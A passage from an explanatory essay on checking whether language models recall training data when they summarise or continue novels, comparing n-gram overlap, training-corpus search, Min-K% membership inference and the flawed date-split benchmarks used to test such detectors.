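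When the model that Wu and colleagues trained misread a request for a character's "hand" in a dance as a marriage proposal, it was probably relying on the passage in its prompt rather than a remembered plot. Memory could still have contributed, because a model that has learned that *Pride and Prejudice* is full of proposals may be quicker to interpret "hand" as "hand in marriage". A researcher could test this by putting the same passage, with new names, into an unrelated story. If the model still reported a proposal, the wording of the passage would be enough to explain the mistake.

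Other slips show how a system produced its output. Kim and Kim's system summarizes a book in sections and then compresses the results, and its summary of *Sense and Sensibility* contains phrases such as "In the previous summary". These phrases are good evidence that the final text came from summaries of separate sections, but they don't show whether the model used its memory of Austen when it wrote the section summaries.

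### Comparing the wording with a reference

A reader who suspects that a model has memorized a study guide can compare the model's output with the guide. The usual method is to count the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that the two texts share. For example, "Elizabeth refuses Darcy's first proposal" contains two 4-grams, "Elizabeth refuses Darcy's first" and "refuses Darcy's first proposal". The overlap is the percentage of n-grams in one text that also appear in the other.

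Kim and Kim used this method to check whether Mistral Large, the model behind their system, had memorized the reference summaries in four benchmarks. They had the model write summaries without their system and compared these with the references. On BookSum, which supplied 17 books, the overlap was 2.00% for 4-grams and 0.15% for 8-grams. They conclude that contamination was "negligible" and that the model had not memorized the references.

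The 8-gram figure is good evidence that the model wasn't reciting long stretches of the references. But it is an average, so individual summaries could contain some copying. If 2.5% of the 8-grams in one book's summary matched and none matched in the other 16, the average would still be 0.15%.

The larger problem is that a model can use what it has learned without repeating the wording. Compare these two sentences:

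> Elizabeth refuses Darcy's first proposal because she believes he ruined Wickham.

> Convinced that Darcy wronged Wickham, Elizabeth turns down his first offer of marriage.

The two sentences report the same event and motive, but none of the eight 4-grams in the first appears in the second. A model that had learned the entire plot from BookSum's references could retell it this way with close to zero overlap. Low overlap therefore shows that the model did not copy much wording, but it can't establish that contamination was negligible.

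Some overlap can also occur without memorization. BookSum's reference and Mistral Large's summary of *Sense and Sensibility* share the 4-gram "is secretly engaged to", which is the normal way to describe Edward's situation with Lucy Steele. Interpreting a figure of 2% requires knowing how much two people's independent summaries of the same book overlap, which Kim and Kim don't report. It would also help to give the model the first few words of each reference and see whether it continued correctly, as GPT-4 did with several of BookSum's references in the *BooookScore* study.

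Researchers still draw similar conclusions when they find no matching text. Chan, Chung and colleagues (2026) built *MuSeToM*, a test of how models reason about other people's beliefs, from stories in two older public datasets. To check for contamination, they named each dataset and asked models for an example from it. They also gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for the second. They found no matches in 100 trials of each combination of model, dataset and method.

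They conclude that contamination "may not be a primary concern", but concede that they can't rule it out. With no matches in 100 trials, the true match rate could still be as high as about 3%. More importantly, a model might remember what happens in a story without being able to produce its second sentence. Their stronger argument is that they added new evidence and questions to the stories, so a model couldn't simply repeat the old answers.

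### How much of a story already exists online

When a model writes a story from a short prompt, there is no obvious text to compare it with. A program can instead search the web for runs of words from the story and calculate what share of the story the matches cover. The Creativity Index, a 2024 measure, works roughly like this and combines the results for several run lengths.

The result depends heavily on the minimum length set for a matching run. Suppose 100 words of a 500-word story fall within runs of at least five words that also appear online, but only 10 words fall within runs of at least ten. One could then rebuild 20% of the story from online text by the first standard and 2% by the second. The 20% is not very suspicious, because many five-word phrases are common. Comparing the story with new stories written by people in the same genre would be more meaningful.

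Such measures miss borrowed plots for the same reason n-gram overlap misses paraphrased summaries. The scene that GPT-4.1 wrote from the opening of *A Game of Thrones* follows the novel's prologue closely but doesn't copy its phrases, so it would probably look highly original by these measures.

### Searching the training data

A reader with access to the training data can check whether a suspicious phrase was in it, but the amount of text makes this difficult. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made about 46 terabytes of text searchable, including two public training datasets, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and three months of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Anyone can search the collection through a website, and counting how often a short phrase appears takes less than half a second.

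The method lists every position in the text and sorts the positions alphabetically by the characters that follow. This puts all occurrences of "ruby slippers" together in the list, so the program can find and count them without reading the whole collection. A complete list would be several times the size of the text, so Xu and colleagues keep only every 32nd entry, compress the text, and reconstruct the missing entries as needed during a search. This reduces the index to 44% of the size of the original text.

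They used the system to check 24 benchmarks. For each test item, the program took a run of 50 characters starting at every word and calculated the share of these runs found in the collection:

η = runs found / all runs

They called an item "clean" if η was below 20%, "dirty" if it was 80% or more, and "suspicious" in between. If a passage has 60 such runs and 51 of them appear in the collection, η is 85% and the passage is dirty. Twelve of the benchmarks had a noticeable number of contaminated items, and the highest rate was about 40%, for the reading test SQuAD. For reading tests, though, the program checked the passages rather than the questions, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so most of them are very likely online.

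The same kind of search can trace an output to its possible sources. A tracing tool finds the longest runs of words in the output that also appear in the training data, then shows the documents that contain them. The Allen Institute for AI offers such a tool, OLMoTrace, for its OLMo models, whose training data is public.

If the prompt contains a famous book such as *Pride and Prejudice* and the model quotes it, a tracing tool will find the quotation in the training data too. A match is evidence of recall only if the words are missing from the prompt, so a reader should remove everything in the output that also appears in the prompt and then trace the rest.

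An exact search also misses paraphrases and anything outside the indexed collection. Most leading companies don't publish their training data, and some models have trained on books that aren't on the open web. A phrase's presence in Common Crawl shows that a company could have trained on it, but not that the company did. Its absence is even weaker evidence about training, because the phrase could be in a licensed or pirated collection.

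### Scoring a text with Min-K%

Membership inference requires the probability the model gives to each token of a text, but not the training data. The reader would normally apply it to the novel or a study guide rather than to the model's own summary. A model tends to give high probabilities to words it has just chosen, so a high score for its own output would mean little.

One of the best-known methods is Min-K%, which dates from 2023. It is based on the idea that an unfamiliar text will contain a few words that the model finds very surprising, while a text from the training data will contain fewer of them. It therefore ignores the easy tokens and averages the logarithms of the lowest probabilities:

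Min-K%(x) = (1 / |E|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in E

Here x is the text, xᵢ is its i-th token, E is the set of the K% of tokens that the model gave the lowest probabilities, and |E| is the number of tokens in E. The closer the score is to zero, the more likely it is that the text was in the training data.

If two passages have ten tokens each and K is 20, only the two least likely tokens in each passage count. In the first passage, the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, whose natural logarithms are −1.61 and −2.30. The score is their average, −1.96. In the second, the two lowest probabilities are 0.02 and 0.005, and the score is −4.61. With a threshold of −3, the method would classify the first passage as seen and the second as new.

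The score also depends on how predictable the text is. A cliché-ridden romance that the model has never seen could score higher than an experimental poem from its training data. The method needs a fair test on texts known to be in or out of the training data, which the usual tests did not provide.

### Detectors that may have recognized the period

Researchers often don't know which texts a model was trained on, so many have used dates to separate seen texts from unseen ones. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, contains Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 and from after the start of 2023. Models had probably seen the older articles, and the tested models can't have seen the newer ones. BookMIA does the same with books, using Books3 for the seen books and books first published in 2023 or later for the unseen ones. A detector could do well on either set by recognizing when a text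 was written.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well they could identify the texts a language model had seen without using the model. For WikiMIA, they extracted the dates mentioned in each text and guessed that the model had seen it if the latest date was before 2023. This rule caught 52.3% of the seen texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the new ones. At the same error rate, the best published detector had caught 43.2%. A simple classifier based only on which words appeared in a text caught 94.7%.

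They did the same for eight test sets and beat the best published result on all of them. On BookMIA, they measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen seen text higher than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 50%. Min-K% had scored 88.0%, and the word classifier scored 91.4%.

The BookMIA comparison slightly favors the classifier, because Das and colleagues trained it on other passages from the same collection, so it could learn the names of characters and places. When they made sure that no author appeared in both the training and test passages, its score fell to 80.3%, below that of Min-K%. But that is still far above chance, even though the classifier can't detect whether a model was trained on a passage. Min-K%'s score of 88% on BookMIA is therefore poor evidence that Min-K% can detect this.

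Das and colleagues showed that detectors could have succeeded by recognizing when a text was written. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) gives more direct evidence that they did. It compared Wikipedia text held out of a model's training data with Wikipedia text from after 2023. The model had seen neither, so a real test of membership should have found no difference, but Min-K% and similar methods still separated the two groups.

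*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons why the task is so hard. A model that makes one pass over an enormous dataset may retain little of any single text. New texts also share many phrases with old ones, so the line between seen and unseen is unclear. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it. Novels have this problem too. A new edition of *Pride and Prejudice* with modernized spelling might not be in the training data, but it would be a mistake to treat it as unseen.

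### Results on fairer tests

Some researchers have continued to use the old test sets. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.958 on WikiMIA. The models it tests have training dates that fit the split, so the new articles do postdate training, but the old and new articles still come from different periods. Its method learns from labeled examples, so it may have learned to recognize that difference. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges that WikiMIA-24, a version of the set with updated dates, probably has the same flaw.

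*CheckMIABench* (2026) built a better test using Pythia, a family of models with public training data. It took models partway through training and compared texts they had already been trained on with texts scheduled for later in training. Classifiers without access to the model could not separate the two groups, so a text's period no longer revealed which group it belonged to. Existing detectors had limited success on this test.

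In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared texts from the training data of OLMo 2 with similar texts from outside it. They matched vocabulary in every category, and dates and quality where they could. Of the 15 methods they tested that need no labeled examples, the best had an average AUC of 0.68. It is one of the oldest and simplest, and compares how well the model predicts a text with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it. Min-K% reached 0.66. Methods that worked reasonably well overall averaged 0.86 on purpose-built math problems but only 0.59 on everything else.

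When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the texts, scores changed by up to 0.42, with some rising and others falling. An unfair test can therefore make a detector look better or worse, and there is no simple correction.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues ran an even better controlled experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's main training with the chosen documents included, and compared the result with the original model, which was trained on the same data without them.

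For new documents that the model had seen once, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.527, barely better than guessing. Comparing the model's probabilities with those of the original model raised the AUC to 0.767. Even then, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen documents caught only 3.8% of the seen ones. Outsiders normally don't have a comparison model this close to the one they are testing.

Repetition made detection much easier. With the original model for comparison, the method caught 6% of scientific papers that the model had seen once, 41% of those it had seen four times and 79% of those it had seen eight times. The last two figures are imprecise because each is based on only about 100 pairs. Groups of documents were also easier to detect than single ones. With matched unseen documents for comparison, 13 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the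 group.

Banaei and colleagues also found that training a model on some papers made it better at predicting other papers it had never seen. This effect was nearly twice as large as the added effect of seeing a particular paper once. If the same is true of fiction, a model that has read many fantasy novels might appear to have read a new one. A reader would need to compare the new novel with other fantasy novels the model hasn't read, not just with any unseen text.

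Neither of the two OLMo studies tested novels. A famous novel should be much easier to detect than a paper that the model was trained on only once, because the training data probably contains many copies of the novel. But membership inference is least reliable for obscure books, where it would be most useful.

### The checks compared

| Check | Access needed | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
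|---|---|---|---|
| Details missing from the text | The output and the supplied text | Recall, if the detail matches another version of the story | Little, since most remembered details are also in the book |
| Cut ending | The ability to run the model again | The model recalled the ending, if it could not have guessed it | The model did not add the ending, but may have used recall elsewhere |
| Mistakes shared with a known source | The output and the suspected source | The model probably learned from that source or a copy | Almost nothing |
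| N-gram overlap | Reference texts | Copied wording, if the matches are long | The model did not recite those texts, but may know their content |
| Corpus search and tracing | Searchable training data | The wording was available in training; recall is likely only if the prompt lacks it | The indexed data has no exact copy, but may have a paraphrase |
| Min-K% and similar scores | Token probabilities and comparable unseen texts | The model may have trained on the text | Little, especially for a text it saw only once |
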